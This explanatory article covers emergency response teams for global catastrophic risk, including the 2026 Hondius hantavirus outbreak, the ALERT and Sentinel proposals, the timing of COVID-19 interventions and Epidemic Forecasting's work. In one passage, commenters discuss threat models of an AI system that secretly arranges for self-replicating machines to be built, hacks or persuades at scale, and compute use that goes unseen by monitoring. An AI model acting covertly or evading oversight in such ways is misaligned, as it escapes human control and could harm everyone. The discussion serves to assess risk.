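# Emergency response teams for catastrophic risk

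## What is an emergency response team for catastrophic risk?

An emergency response team for catastrophic risk is a group formed in advance so that it can act within days when a global catastrophe may be starting. Governments, international agencies and companies have long run response teams for particular dangers, such as epidemics and computer attacks. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, a few charities and independent researchers have also tried to build teams for the largest dangers, whatever their cause. Some of these teams forecast or advise, and others travel to the scene.

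An outbreak in the spring of 2026 shows why that matters. On 2 May the United Kingdom notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of severe respiratory illness aboard a Dutch-flagged cruise ship, the MV Hondius. Laboratories identified Andes virus. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, but ECDC's *Cruise ship hantavirus outbreak* describes Andes virus as the only one that passes from person to person. The ship had set out with 149 people, according to Euronews (2026), and some had already left, including a man who had flown home to Switzerland via South Africa and Qatar. By 8 May WHO (2026) had counted eight cases and three deaths. No vaccine or specific treatment existed, and symptoms could take up to eight weeks to appear, so a week after the UK's notification nobody could say how many people were carrying the virus. By 13 May WHO (2026) had counted 11 cases, including a French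 passenger who fell ill on the way home.

A newly formed team would have spent that second week making arrangements that existing bodies had made long before. Every country involved already had a designated contact office under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how states report outbreaks, and these offices exchanged passenger and crew lists. WHO sent them guidance and case forms through a secure website that was already running. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the European Union's disease agency, had an expert aboard by 6 May and sent another expert and two fellows on 9 May, according to ECDC's *Andes hantavirus outbreak*. Spain had requested them through the EU Health Task Force, a channel by which countries can ask the agency for staff. Equally able epidemiologists who first met on 9 May could have built a model of the outbreak,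 but it is hard to see how they could have obtained the passenger list, let alone put someone on the ship.

The outbreak ended at 13 cases and three deaths, all among people who had travelled on the Hondius. WHO (2026) reported that health authorities had followed contacts in 33 countries and territories, and that 317 people at high risk had completed quarantine. Preparation was not the only reason the outbreak stayed small, because Andes virus spreads poorly, usually through close and prolonged contact. WHO rated the global risk as low on 8 May. UN Geneva (2026) reported that WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told journalists two days later that "this is not another COVID". The same people with the same arrangements might not have contained a more contagious virus.

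### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. An existential risk is one that could also end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The distinction matters a great deal to philosophers who compare the two, because an existential catastrophe would take away the whole future as well as the lives of people now living. It is much less useful to someone responding to an outbreak in its second week, who may not know how many people are ill.

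The first weeks of COVID-19 are a fair example. On 16 January 2020, Wuhan had 41 confirmed cases (Imai, Dorigatti et al., 2020). The next day, Imai and colleagues, whose group at Imperial College London was already a WHO collaborating centre for disease modelling, published *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*. Three infected travellers had been found abroad, two in Thailand and one in Japan. From flight and population data, Imai and colleagues estimated that an infected person in Wuhan had a 1 in 574 chance of travelling overseas before seeking medical care. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 3 × 574, or roughly 1,700, in the city. The published estimate was 1,723, with a 95% confidence interval from 427 to 4,471. The best available estimate of how many people were already ill thus had a tenfold range, and the eventual death toll depended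 on other things that nobody had yet measured.

Outbreaks that pose very different dangers can also have similar small case counts early on. In mid-May 2026, while the Hondius passengers were in quarantine, eastern Congo had eight laboratory-confirmed cases of Ebola, the same number as the ship's total a week earlier. But it also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal alarm that its head can raise, but judged that the outbreak fell short of a "pandemic emergency". Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) quotes the agency on "significant uncertainties" about the outbreak's true scale.

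*Hinges and crises*, an essay on the lessons of COVID-19, grants that existential and merely catastrophic risks are clearly distinct in philosophy, but points out that the final scale of a danger may be hard to judge in practice. If so, a team that responds only to existential risks will tend to recognize them too late. The alternative is to respond to smaller emergencies as well, which will sometimes mean responding to events that other people could have handled.

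### Prevention, preparedness, response and recovery

Emergency managers commonly divide their work into four stages. Prevention makes a disaster less likely, as when a laboratory tightens its safety rules. Preparedness covers what people set up in case prevention fails, such as stockpiles, plans, contracts and trained staff. EA Forum's *Emergency response* defines response as "the set of actions taken during and immediately following a disaster". Recovery restores what the disaster damaged and can take years.

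An emergency response team does its visible work in the response stage but spends most of its time on preparedness. Its members recruit, train, keep up their contacts and watch for warning signs. In many designs, a separate foresight team watches for these signs, estimates probabilities and raises the alarm. Governments and aid agencies, which have far larger budgets, handle most of the recovery.

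Whether an action counts as response or prevention depends on which event is meant. Isolating the passengers of the Hondius was a response to a hantavirus outbreak. If the virus had been more contagious, the same quarantine would have counted as preventing a pandemic. Much of what these teams hope to do is respond to something small, or at least early, to prevent something very large.

### Sponsors, staffing and what a team can supply

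What a team can do depends largely on who sponsors it and whether its members are already at work when the emergency starts.

A state can give its team legal powers, such as the power to order a quarantine, but these apply only within its borders. International bodies work across borders but generally need the consent of the countries concerned. WHO and the World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency, both run what political scientist Eijking calls rapid response mechanisms, which produce expert knowledge to a deadline. Eijking argues that expertise produced under time pressure differs in substance from other kinds. A company's team knows its own systems and can change them freely, but has little say over anyone else's. Charities can choose whichever risk they think others neglect, but they have no formal power and must persuade someone who does.

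A standing team employs its members full time to prepare and respond. It can start at once, but its sponsor also has to pay for it in years without an emergency. Jan_Kulveit and technicalities (2022), in *Case for emergency response teams*, doubted that this would work for a charity, because the people it would most want have too many other valuable things to do. They had helped to run Epidemic Forecasting, a research group that formed during COVID-19, and they proposed a reserve instead, called the Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT. ("Longtermists" give great weight to effects on the far future.) ALERT would have 30 to 50 reservists with other jobs who could switch to an emergency on two days' notice with a probability above 90%. A dormant institution would support them, with its legal papers and funding in place, managers on call and one person watching for emergencies.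 Everyone would meet once a year for an exercise of 7 to 14 days.

The proposal has reservists working in teams of five to ten. If each member has an independent 90% chance of turning up, a team of five will be complete about 59% of the time, and a team of ten only about 35%. The chances aren't really independent, because a pandemic that activates the team will also keep its doctors busy in their own hospitals. A reserve therefore needs many more people on its list than places to fill.

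An ad hoc team forms only after the emergency has begun. It requires no resources beforehand and can recruit for the specific problem, but its members have to learn to work together during the emergency. Epidemic Forecasting was an ad hoc team. Jan_Kulveit and technicalities thought it functioned only because its core members already knew each other, and believed that training together beforehand would have made them much more effective.

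| Team | Sponsor | Staffing | What it offers or offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial College modelling group | University, with WHO designation | Existing research centre | Estimates of case numbers |
| EU Health Task Force | EU disease agency | Agency experts and fellows | Field work and advice |
| Epidemic Forecasting | Independent researchers | Ad hoc | Research, advice to governments |
| VaccinateCA | Volunteers, mostly from technology firms | Ad hoc | Data on where to find COVID-19 vaccines |
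| ALERT (as proposed) | Charity | Reserve, with a small permanent staff | Research, modelling, policy advice |
| Sentinel | Charity | Foresight team plus reserve | Warnings, then whatever the emergency needs |

Besides analysis and advice, an emergency response team can supply coordination, field work, money or technical repair. In their *Sentinel funding memo* (2024), Sentinel's founders, Nuño Sempere and Rai Sur, describe two roles for the team. If a capable organisation already exists, the team should get it to act sooner, mostly by sending the right message to the right person. If none exists, the team should do the job itself until someone better placed appears. Their examples include setting up websites, collecting data on the ground, deploying defences against cyberattacks and passing donations to wherever they are useful.

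Sentinel's *Emergency response team* gives a more physical example. A group of forecasters with close ties to the charity foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead, and a response team, had one existed, might have flown people out before Ukraine began its draft. It is unclear whether a small charity could have done this on any scale, but the example shows that the idea covers much more than writing reports.

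### Speed and the OODA loop

People who plan such teams often borrow the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a concept from military strategy that White (2026) credits to John Boyd. *The OODA Loop*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a driver who rounds a bend and sees an object in the road (observe), recalls that such objects may be dangerous or harmless (orient), chooses to slow down (decide), and brakes (act). Slowing down gives the driver time for a second, better look, and the loop begins again.

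The length of the loop is the total time its steps take. In a discussion under *Hinges and crises*, a defender of the idea gave the example of a decision that needs 50 people from five organisations to meet and agree. However quickly such a group gathers its data, it will act late. Suppose that cases double every four days. A team with a two-day loop acts when the outbreak is about 1.4 times as large as the one it observed. With a two-week loop, the outbreak is about 11 times as large.

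But speed alone is a poor guide. In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) warns military planners against treating the loop as a race, and the warning also applies to emergency response teams. A team can complete the loop quickly and still misread the situation, for example by mistaking an early count for the true one.

Crises unfold at different speeds. COVID-19 unfolded over weeks and months, and its effects lasted for years. An industrial accident takes hours or days, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, while a failure or misuse of AI systems might spread through connected networks in minutes. Writing a book or funding basic research can influence a danger that is decades away, but not one that peaks next month. Reservists on two days' notice can do little about a failure that is over within hours, so staff already on shift and automatic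 safeguards have to handle it, though reservists may still help with the weeks of confusion afterwards.

### Which emergencies the original proposal covered

Jan_Kulveit and technicalities sorted possible emergencies into good, uncertain and bad candidates for ALERT. Their model of a good candidate was COVID-19, when a team could have published early scenarios, kept datasets on what each government was doing, built tools and advised policymakers. The two writers also listed RAMP, an ad hoc British effort in which academics reviewed hundreds of new COVID-19 papers within days so that civil servants could tell sound evidence from bad.

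The other good candidate was a massive geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that follows an eruption on the Sun and can knock out power grids. The proposal doesn't explain why it was included. A plausible reason is that such a storm could hit many countries at once and few organisations specialise in dealing with the consequences.

Rapid vaccine development was an uncertain case because most of the work is in regulation, manufacturing, supply chains and deals with governments, where a team of generalist researchers would add little. Humanitarian crises after local or regional natural disasters were clearly outside the proposed team's scope. They require different skills, many organisations already specialise in them, and the team would have had no particular advantage.

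*Case for emergency response teams* keeps the list short because it expects most of the team's value to come from events that nobody had yet thought of. It admits that such events would be hard to recognise, and asks whether a diplomatic proposal to loosen a nuclear treaty would count. In the forum discussion in October 2022, co-author Gavin Leech said that ALERT would activate for some events that posed no existential threat, partly to learn about parts of the world that are hard to study at other times. He was more doubtful about nuclear war, because he thought that outsiders with "mere research and data" could seldom influence conflicts between great powers.

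Charles He, a commenter in that discussion, disagreed with excluding humanitarian work. He had imagined a team that would direct volunteers and money in crises like those in Afghanistan and Ukraine. It would involve hundreds of people and make decisions within hours. In his view, this would do more tangible good and build a reputation that a group of advisers could not. Leech replied that ALERT did not plan to do humanitarian work or move much equipment, and named other organisations that did. Charles He answered that none of them filled the gap he had in mind.

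## Why prepare to act during a crisis instead of only preventing it?

Most people who work on global catastrophic risk try to prevent catastrophes. This is a sensible default, since keeping a virus inside the laboratory makes contact tracing unnecessary. To justify having a response team as well, supporters have to show that some useful work can only be done once a crisis has begun, and that people who have not prepared will do it badly.

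### Influence in short periods

Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech, who proposed ALERT, made the argument in *Hinges and crises* in March 2022. They begin from the "hinge of history", a period in which people have unusually great influence over the whole future of humanity. Many longtermists believe that we are living in one now. From there the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Influence over the long-term future comes in bursts. If this century is a hinge, some years and months in it will matter far more than others.
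2. Some of those periods will look like crises to the people living through them.
3. During a crisis it becomes easier to tell what would help, more people and money go to the problem, and governments consider policies that they would have rejected a year earlier.
4. Acting well at such a time depends on things that people can build beforehand, such as a policy proposal in a drawer, a team of experts or a network of contacts.
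5. Few people concerned with the long-term future have built them.

People should prepare to act during a crisis, and they can do so without giving up prevention. In the ALERT proposal, Jan_Kulveit and technicalities (Leech) allow that sustained work long beforehand may be the best way to influence some crises. They claim only that in many cases the best realistic chance comes "while they are happening".

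The claim that influence comes in bursts is supported more by plausibility than by evidence, but it is hard to deny, since it would be strange if every month of a century mattered equally. A reader who doubts the idea of a hinge period can restate the argument in terms of lives saved in the next pandemic. But the claim doesn't establish who has the influence. A month may matter enormously because a few ministers are making decisions that nobody else can affect.

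Some of these periods will probably look like crises, but many crises barely change the long-term future. *Hinges and crises* concedes that COVID-19 may have been such a crisis. Kulveit had put aside research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to work on the pandemic. He writes that none of the essay's reasons would have been enough for him on its own. His main reason was that the pandemic let him test his beliefs about how the world works.

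Some policies suddenly became possible during the pandemic. Western governments closed their borders completely, kept people at home for long periods and made unconditional payments to much of the population. Manufacturers put mRNA vaccines into production. Kulveit and Leech add that people missed many other opportunities, and they want a prepared team to act on such opportunities in future crises.

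### What political science adds

Haydn Belfield, commenting on Jan_Kulveit and technicalities' proposal, disliked the words "hinge" and "hingey" and recommended "critical juncture", a term that political scientists already use and have tested against historical cases. *The Study of Critical Junctures*, by Capoccia and Kelemen, describes a common view that institutions are stable for long periods, with occasional brief phases when larger changes are possible. Capoccia explains in *Critical Junctures* that he and Kelemen define a critical juncture by the "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices in a short period will affect the outcome under study.

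This literature supports Kulveit and Leech on one important point. Capoccia stresses that earlier conditions limit the options at a critical juncture. If so, a proposal written and costed two years earlier may be available when an equally good idea that is only a few days old is not.

Capoccia and Kelemen are less encouraging about who makes the difference. They advise historians to concentrate on decisions by powerful actors, because in politics these usually matter more than an accumulation of small events. They also allow for "near misses", in which people propose a change, nearly adopt it and then return to the old arrangement. Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, separates the conditions that loosen constraints from the conditions that produce a particular change. A crisis may loosen constraints without creating the conditions that produce a particular change.

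A crisis can even make reform harder. Capoccia discusses the political scientist Thomas Ertman's account of Britain's 1832 Reform Act, which changed the system of parliamentary representation. Ertman puts great weight on the personal choices of two politicians, Peel and Wellington. He also describes how demand for reform, which dated from the mid-eighteenth century, rose in periods of economic distress but fell during national emergencies. A national emergency would therefore have been a bad time to press for reform.

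A response team also has to recognize a critical juncture as it unfolds, without the hindsight historians have. Some are easier to recognize because officials announce them. Belfield's examples were mostly new laws and policies, such as the European Union's decision to regulate AI and the United Nations' review of its framework for reducing disaster risk. People had responded quickly to these through informal networks of trusted colleagues. Belfield thought a larger group of willing helpers would improve on that.

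### Dividing the work by speed

People who work on catastrophic risks usually divide the field by danger, such as pandemics or AI. *Hinges and crises* proposes also dividing it by the length of the OODA loop, the time it takes to observe, orient, decide and act. People who work on the same danger need the same subject knowledge, whether they are writing a textbook or answering a minister's question that afternoon. Many skills, however, depend on the timescale. For example, anyone who wants an emergency regulation within days must know how governments pass one, whatever the danger.

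Kulveit and Leech think that longtermists have focused on work that takes years or decades, such as basic research, books and community building, and have done almost nothing to prepare for acting within months, weeks or days. If they are right, one general team could respond to several kinds of danger, which would be much cheaper than having a separate team for each. How well this would work depends on how many of the skills needed for a fast response are common to different dangers. Project management and contacts in government probably carry over from one danger to another, but knowing how a virus spreads does not.

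The lower rows were not quite empty in 2022. In the comments on Jan_Kulveit and technicalities' proposal, Belfield pointed out that ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, already had a plan for rapid response. Peter Wildeford reported that his research organisation, Rethink Priorities, had moved five researchers to full-time COVID-19 work in March 2020. It then kept only one of them on it for another six months, because it had not found opportunities better than its normal work. As Wildeford argued, this is evidence that his organisation could change direction quickly, but it also shows that a capable group can look for work in a crisis and mostly decide to stop. Other small groups, including Epidemic Forecasting and VaccinateCA, found more to do.

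### Surprising events and slow institutions

Sempere and Sur, Sentinel's founders, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In their funding memo, they argue that the most damaging events are often "black swans", rare events that hardly anyone imagined beforehand. Prevention usually requires someone to have imagined the danger. Much of it also rests on theories that may go untested for decades, so a mistaken theory can waste the whole effort. A team that responds once a crisis begins can use facts about the actual danger.

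This is a good argument for general skills and spare money, but a weaker one for Sentinel's own combination of forecasters and responders, because forecasters may also miss an event that nobody imagined. Sempere and Sur partly acknowledge this when they describe a scenario of mass persuasion by AI systems and note that any scenario they can write down is one of the easier ones to imagine.

Their other premise is that large institutions, including governments, adapt too slowly in a crisis. Politicians do become willing to discuss a wider range of policies, but not fast enough. Sempere and Sur see no good reason to expect an institution that handled a small crisis badly to handle a large one better. That seems fair, though a large crisis brings in money and senior attention that a small one never gets. Their argument also doesn't show that an independent group would do better, and such a group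 will usually have even less experience of large crises.

### How much a week is worth

During an outbreak, a long OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) gives cases time to multiply. If cases double every T days and nothing slows them, a delay of d days multiplies their number by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of 3 days, a 7-day delay multiplies cases by about 5, so officials who could have acted at 100 cases face about 500. A second week brings the number to about 2,500, and a delay of just one day adds 26%. If the control measure works equally well whenever it starts, a one-week delay also makes later infections and deaths about five times as high.

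Models of real epidemics give effects of broadly this size. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, reports a simulation in which introducing control measures five days later than the actual date led to 351,874 cases by the end of April, while introducing them five days earlier led to 40,991. The ten-day difference multiplied cases by 8.6, equivalent to doubling every 3.2 days. A German model in the same review found that shifting social distancing by five days changed the total at least threefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because such models generally assume near-exponential growth before the measures begin.

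In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated what starting control measures earlier would have achieved. They used reported infections and deaths, along with data on people's movements, to fit a model of linked local populations and estimate how transmission changed in each county between 15 March and 3 May 2020. They then simulated the epidemic again with control measures starting sooner.

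The preprint estimated that starting social distancing one to two weeks earlier would have averted 62% of reported infections (95% interval 55% to 68%) and 55% of reported deaths (46% to 62%), according to a summary of the same name by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). The published version estimated that starting two weeks earlier would have averted more than a million cases and 59,000 deaths by 3 May, according to Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented Earlier*.

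Johns Hopkins reviewers objected that the preprint lumped all the control measures together, so it could not show which of them mattered. They also thought the results applied mainly to dense metropolitan areas. Another difficulty is that any simulation of this kind moves the public's response to an earlier date, when there were fewer deaths to frighten people into cooperating. Some of the people who escaped infection by 3 May would presumably have caught the virus later, although by then hospitals would have known more about treating it.

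The estimates for England vary more. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* put first-wave deaths at 48,600. Locking down a week earlier could have cut them by a factor of 1.9, to 25,600 (interval 15,900 to 38,400), while waiting another week would have raised them by a factor of 2.7, to 132,800. Both factors are well short of five. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found a larger benefit from moving both voluntary distancing and the lockdown a week earlier, with 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. It also estimated that the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69, so if that is roughly right, the earlier response would have cost less as well as saving lives.

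### When an earlier start gains little

The calculation fails if no available measure works, because starting an ineffective measure a week earlier makes no difference. It also fails once a large share of the population has been infected, because fewer people are left to infect and growth slows even without intervention.

Sometimes it is even better to wait. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* considers a measure so burdensome that people can sustain it only once and for a limited time. Starting it close to the epidemic's peak minimises total infections. If it starts early, most people are still susceptible when it ends, and the epidemic returns. But an earlier start is better for lowering the peak or gaining time to develop a vaccine.

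Kulveit and Leech say that crises are good times to act partly because people understand more about the problem. But understanding takes time, and according to the timing paper, a fast epidemic leaves effectively none before the first decision. A response team may have better information than a planner had ten years earlier, but it will often have to act before the information is good.

People may also change their behaviour without an order. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compared regions that issued such orders at different times and found that timing shifted the peak by only about a day overall. The effect was much stronger for regions that acted late, which might mean an order must come before some threshold date to help much.

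This question became a public dispute in Britain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* challenged the inquiry's statement elsewhere that modelling "has established" the reduction. According to Trust the Evidence's critical commentary, *The Covid Inquiry’s Modelling Problem*, the regulator noted that the modelled scenario moved voluntary changes in behaviour earlier as well as the legal order. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that the wording was too strong, but noted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the regulator was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions about timing.

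The wording matters to a response team because warning the public and persuading a minister are different jobs, and the figure of 23,000 does not separate their benefits.

### Catastrophes that are too fast or invisible

Donald Hobson, commenting on *Hinges and crises*, described a catastrophe in which preparing to act during a crisis would not help. A researcher writes the code for an AI system that turns out to be far more capable than any human. The system secretly arranges for a laboratory to make self-replicating machines, which leave no obvious evidence for about a day. Then everyone dies or, if the system has good aims, wakes up in a utopia. Hobson asked Kulveit for an example of a hinge more like COVID-19, one that unfolds over weeks or years, is at least partly visible, and involves governments and the public.

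Kulveit replied that he gave Hobson's story less weight than some people did, and offered several others. Companies might hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems while everything gradually speeds up. Systems built for persuasion might destabilise politics and help start a war between great powers. An AI system with hacking skills might cause a major disaster that the world then reacts to. In each case, people would be able to notice something happening and have some time to respond.

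Another commenter, JenniferRM, doubted that even Hobson's version could stay hidden. The researcher would see something odd and could tell people, and whoever rented out the computers might also notice. Hobson answered that a researcher who feared being overtaken by rivals would have a reason to keep quiet. The writer gwern supported Hobson by giving an example of how the computers' owner might not notice. He and a colleague had occupied a large number of Google's specialised chips while the monitoring showed them as idle, which mystified the company.

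The exchange did not settle how likely the fast scenario is, but the case for a response team doesn't depend on the answer. *Hinges and crises* already admits that lessons from COVID-19 would be of little use if an AI system escaped control within hours. The objection limits how much a team can achieve. If half of all catastrophic risk lies in events that are over before anyone can meet, even a perfect team can remove at most the other half. Those who think nearly all the risk is of Hobson's kind should put nearly all their money into prevention.

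### Whether prevention is the better buy

Even for slower dangers, prevention may reduce expected losses more for the same money. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p each year and would cause a loss L. If prevention reduces the probability by a fraction a and response reduces the loss by a fraction b, the expected yearly loss falls from pL to (1 − a)(1 − b)pL. For example, if prevention halves the probability and response saves a tenth of the loss, prevention alone removes 50% of the original expected loss, and adding a response team removes another 5%. The team would have to cost no more than a tenth as much as the prevention programme to be equally good value.

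These numbers are only illustrations, and Kulveit and Leech do not estimate either fraction. But the formula does show that a response team adds less the better prevention works, though it adds something unless prevention is perfect. A team can also spread its cost over several dangers, including some that nobody has thought of, while a laboratory safety rule protects against one. But a team only helps in emergencies it reaches in time, and if the catastrophe is existential, it has to succeed before the damage becomes permanent.

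The time a response team takes from its members is probably a bigger drawback than the money it needs, since many of the best candidates already work on prevention. With a reserve, most of that time isn't needed until an emergency comes, but a long emergency could then take a good researcher away from preventing something worse.

### Governments make most of the decisions

In an emergency, governments close the borders, run the hospitals and command the police. Sempere and Sur reply that independent groups have sometimes done better than the state, yet one of their own examples counts against this. Winfried Stöcker, a German doctor, developed a COVID-19 vaccine in his private laboratory and organised a vaccination drive without the usual trials, which he thought would take too long. The authorities took legal action and police interrupted the drive. Sempere and Sur think the vaccine was probably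 worth using, but admit that the authorities may have been right.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government's scientific advisory group gave high-quality advice at great speed, but that ministers limited its effect by not setting clear objectives. In Wales, advisers told the government on 5 October 2020 that further restrictions were needed, but the two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. Another expert would probably not have shortened those 18 days. Earlier in the year, however, too little testing and poor surveillance meant that decision-makers did not know how far the virus had spread, and a credible outside estimate might have changed their minds.

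A small chance of changing a major decision can be valuable. If a team had had a 1% chance of bringing England's first lockdown forward by a week, and doing so would have saved 23,000 lives, the expected benefit would have been 230 lives. Supporters therefore don't have to believe that the team would probably have succeeded. But influence can also make a team more harmful if its advice is wrong. If the team had instead had a 1% chance of persuading ministers to wait another week, the expected loss would have been more than 230 lives.

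### Relying on a rescue

A response team might also make everyone else less careful. A laboratory director who expects experts to contain any leak has less reason to pay for better seals, and a minister may find it easier to fund a visible team than dull precautions.

A government is unlikely to rely on a small charity, so the direct effect is probably small for ALERT or Sentinel. False confidence is a more serious worry. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reports that before COVID-19 many people believed the country was well prepared for a pandemic, and that the health department gave misleading assurances. Both made it harder for decision-makers to recognise the threat. The inquiry nevertheless concluded that real preparation would have saved lives and greatly reduced the economic cost. A team can reduce this danger by running exercises it might fail and publishing the failures, although a charity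 trying to raise money will not always want to.

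## What did small independent teams achieve during COVID-19?

Much of the evidence for small independent teams comes from 2020 and 2021, when people with no official role in the pandemic response formed teams within days. Epidemic Forecasting (EpiFor) and VaccinateCA are the two best documented, and the main account of each comes from the person who led it.

### Why Epidemic Forecasting began

Jan Kulveit started EpiFor early in 2020 because he expected academic epidemic modelling to fail decision-makers. He gives four reasons in a retrospective signed Jan K. Modellers tended to keep their raw results private, so outsiders could not check them. He expected them to prefer advising prestigious clients in America and Britain, which would leave most of the world's population without forecasts. He also expected many to feed their models the number of confirmed cases instead of the number of actual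 infections. Finally, he thought nobody would compare several models in a form non-specialists could use.

He also thought that many good forecasts would not be the ones policymakers needed. A forecast of next month's deaths usually includes a guess about what the government will do. That is fine for an onlooker, but a minister choosing between two policies needs a separate forecast of deaths under each.

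Kulveit spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act. When nobody did, he recruited colleagues from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, and friends from the Czech effective altruism community. (Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can.)

Kulveit writes that, in hindsight, all of his expectations were correct, which seems too generous. One academic group published weekly forecasts of deaths online from 8 March 2020, for every country with sustained transmission. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) describes the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a US project that combined the forecasts of many teams. But both efforts forecast only about four weeks ahead. Kulveit wanted scenarios that ran for months and varied with the policy chosen, and he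 may well have been right that most countries lacked them.

### Combining forecasters with models

An epidemic model requires an estimate of how many people are infected at the start. Early in 2020, the true number was often ten or a hundred times the official count. If cases double every three days, a model that starts with a fiftyfold undercount is about 17 days behind the epidemic.

EpiFor asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate the unknown quantities for a few countries. The team extended these estimates to the rest of the world with several simple mathematical models and fed the results into a large epidemic model. A public dashboard let users choose a strategy and how strongly to apply it, and showed them what the model predicted.

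Kulveit claims that the dashboard at one point had the world's best estimates of actual case numbers, though he doesn't say how he compared them with others. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for the general method. It reports that combined human forecasts were accurate and often beat computational models. However, the study did not test EpiFor's hybrid, and several of its authors worked for forecasting organisations. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had also contributed to EpiFor.

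Academic reviewers were harder to convince. The team found that reviewers tended to consider estimates from skilled guessers unrigorous and ask for the estimates to be removed.

### Whom EpiFor advised and whom it turned away

The dashboard went viral in several countries, but not in English-speaking ones. EpiFor offered free custom forecasts to decision-makers who would otherwise have had to go through a slow procurement process, and it soon had more requests than it could handle. It gave priority to the largest clients, advising several state-level governments in Pakistan and joining a modelling consortium run by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. It turned down the health ministry of another country with more than 100 million people, some smaller countries and various charities.

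These requests are good evidence that governments wanted help they weren't getting, but much weaker evidence that the help improved any decisions, because Kulveit does not describe what the Pakistani governments did with the forecasts.

*Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such clients found useful. It draws on a survey of 143 people from 46 countries and interviews with 13, most of whom had taken part in discussions of COVID-19 policy. Respondents picked the projected impact of interventions more often than any other metric, at 65%. Interviewees in countries as different as Sweden, Zimbabwe and Laos described comparing scenarios before choosing a measure. Both findings suggest that EpiFor's design was sound on this point.

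The findings were less favorable to the dashboard. About 40% of respondents had received forecasts through interactive dashboards, but they preferred graphs and short policy briefs, and they trusted forecasts more when they could talk to the people who made them. EpiFor's emphasis on uncertainty may have suited some clients better than others. In high-income countries, 18 of 25 respondents said an explicit statement of uncertainty gave them confidence in a forecast, compared with 3 of 13 in low-income countries. Some interviewees described active resistance to models that foreigners had built without consulting anyone local.

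Christen and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and asked people to recall events from several years earlier, so the comparisons between richer and poorer countries are only suggestive. Still, EpiFor's direct work with a few governments was probably worth more per client than its website, though unfortunately a small team could not expand that work.

### Which government measures worked?

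Clients wanted to know how much each restriction reduced transmission, and in mid-March 2020 EpiFor members began building a statistical model to estimate this. On 30 March a team at Imperial College London published an influential estimate of the combined effect of restrictions in Europe, but the team had too little data to separate the effects of individual measures. They used "lockdown" for the whole package, which Kulveit thinks may have encouraged people to see the choice as lockdown or nothing.

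Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues published the resulting study, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, in *Science* in December 2020. It used data from 41 countries, 34 of them European, between 22 January and 30 May 2020. Governments had introduced different measures on different dates and in different orders, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each measure separately, much as one can work out the price of each item in a shop from enough receipts with different combinations of items.

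The model first used reported cases and deaths to infer how many people had become infected each day. From this it inferred the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. It then related R to the measures in force:

R(t, c) = R₀(c) × exp(−α₁x₁) × exp(−α₂x₂) × …

Here R₀(c) is the reproduction number in country c without any measures. Each x is 1 if a measure is in force on day t and 0 otherwise, and each α is the strength of that measure, which may vary somewhat between countries. Because the effects multiply, a measure that cuts R by a third lowers it by a smaller amount when R is already low.

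| Measure | Estimated reduction in R | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Limiting gatherings to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Closing some high-risk businesses | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Closing most nonessential businesses | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 16% to 54% |
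| Adding a stay-at-home order to all the others | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The average R₀ was 3.3. Closing schools and universities, closing high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people would together have reduced R to about 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58, or 0.97. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1, so on these central estimates some governments could have controlled the first wave without ordering everyone to stay at home. But 0.97 is only just below 1, and the intervals around the estimates are wide, partly because the same measure worked better in some countries than in others.

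Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis under 206 alternative conditions, for example by leaving out countries or changing the assumed delay between infection and death. The effect of closing schools and universities stayed above 35% in 96% of these conditions, and the added effect of a stay-at-home order stayed below 17.5% in 96%. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain than the ranking of the measures. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* reanalysed the data with its own model and found generally smaller effects but a very similar ranking.

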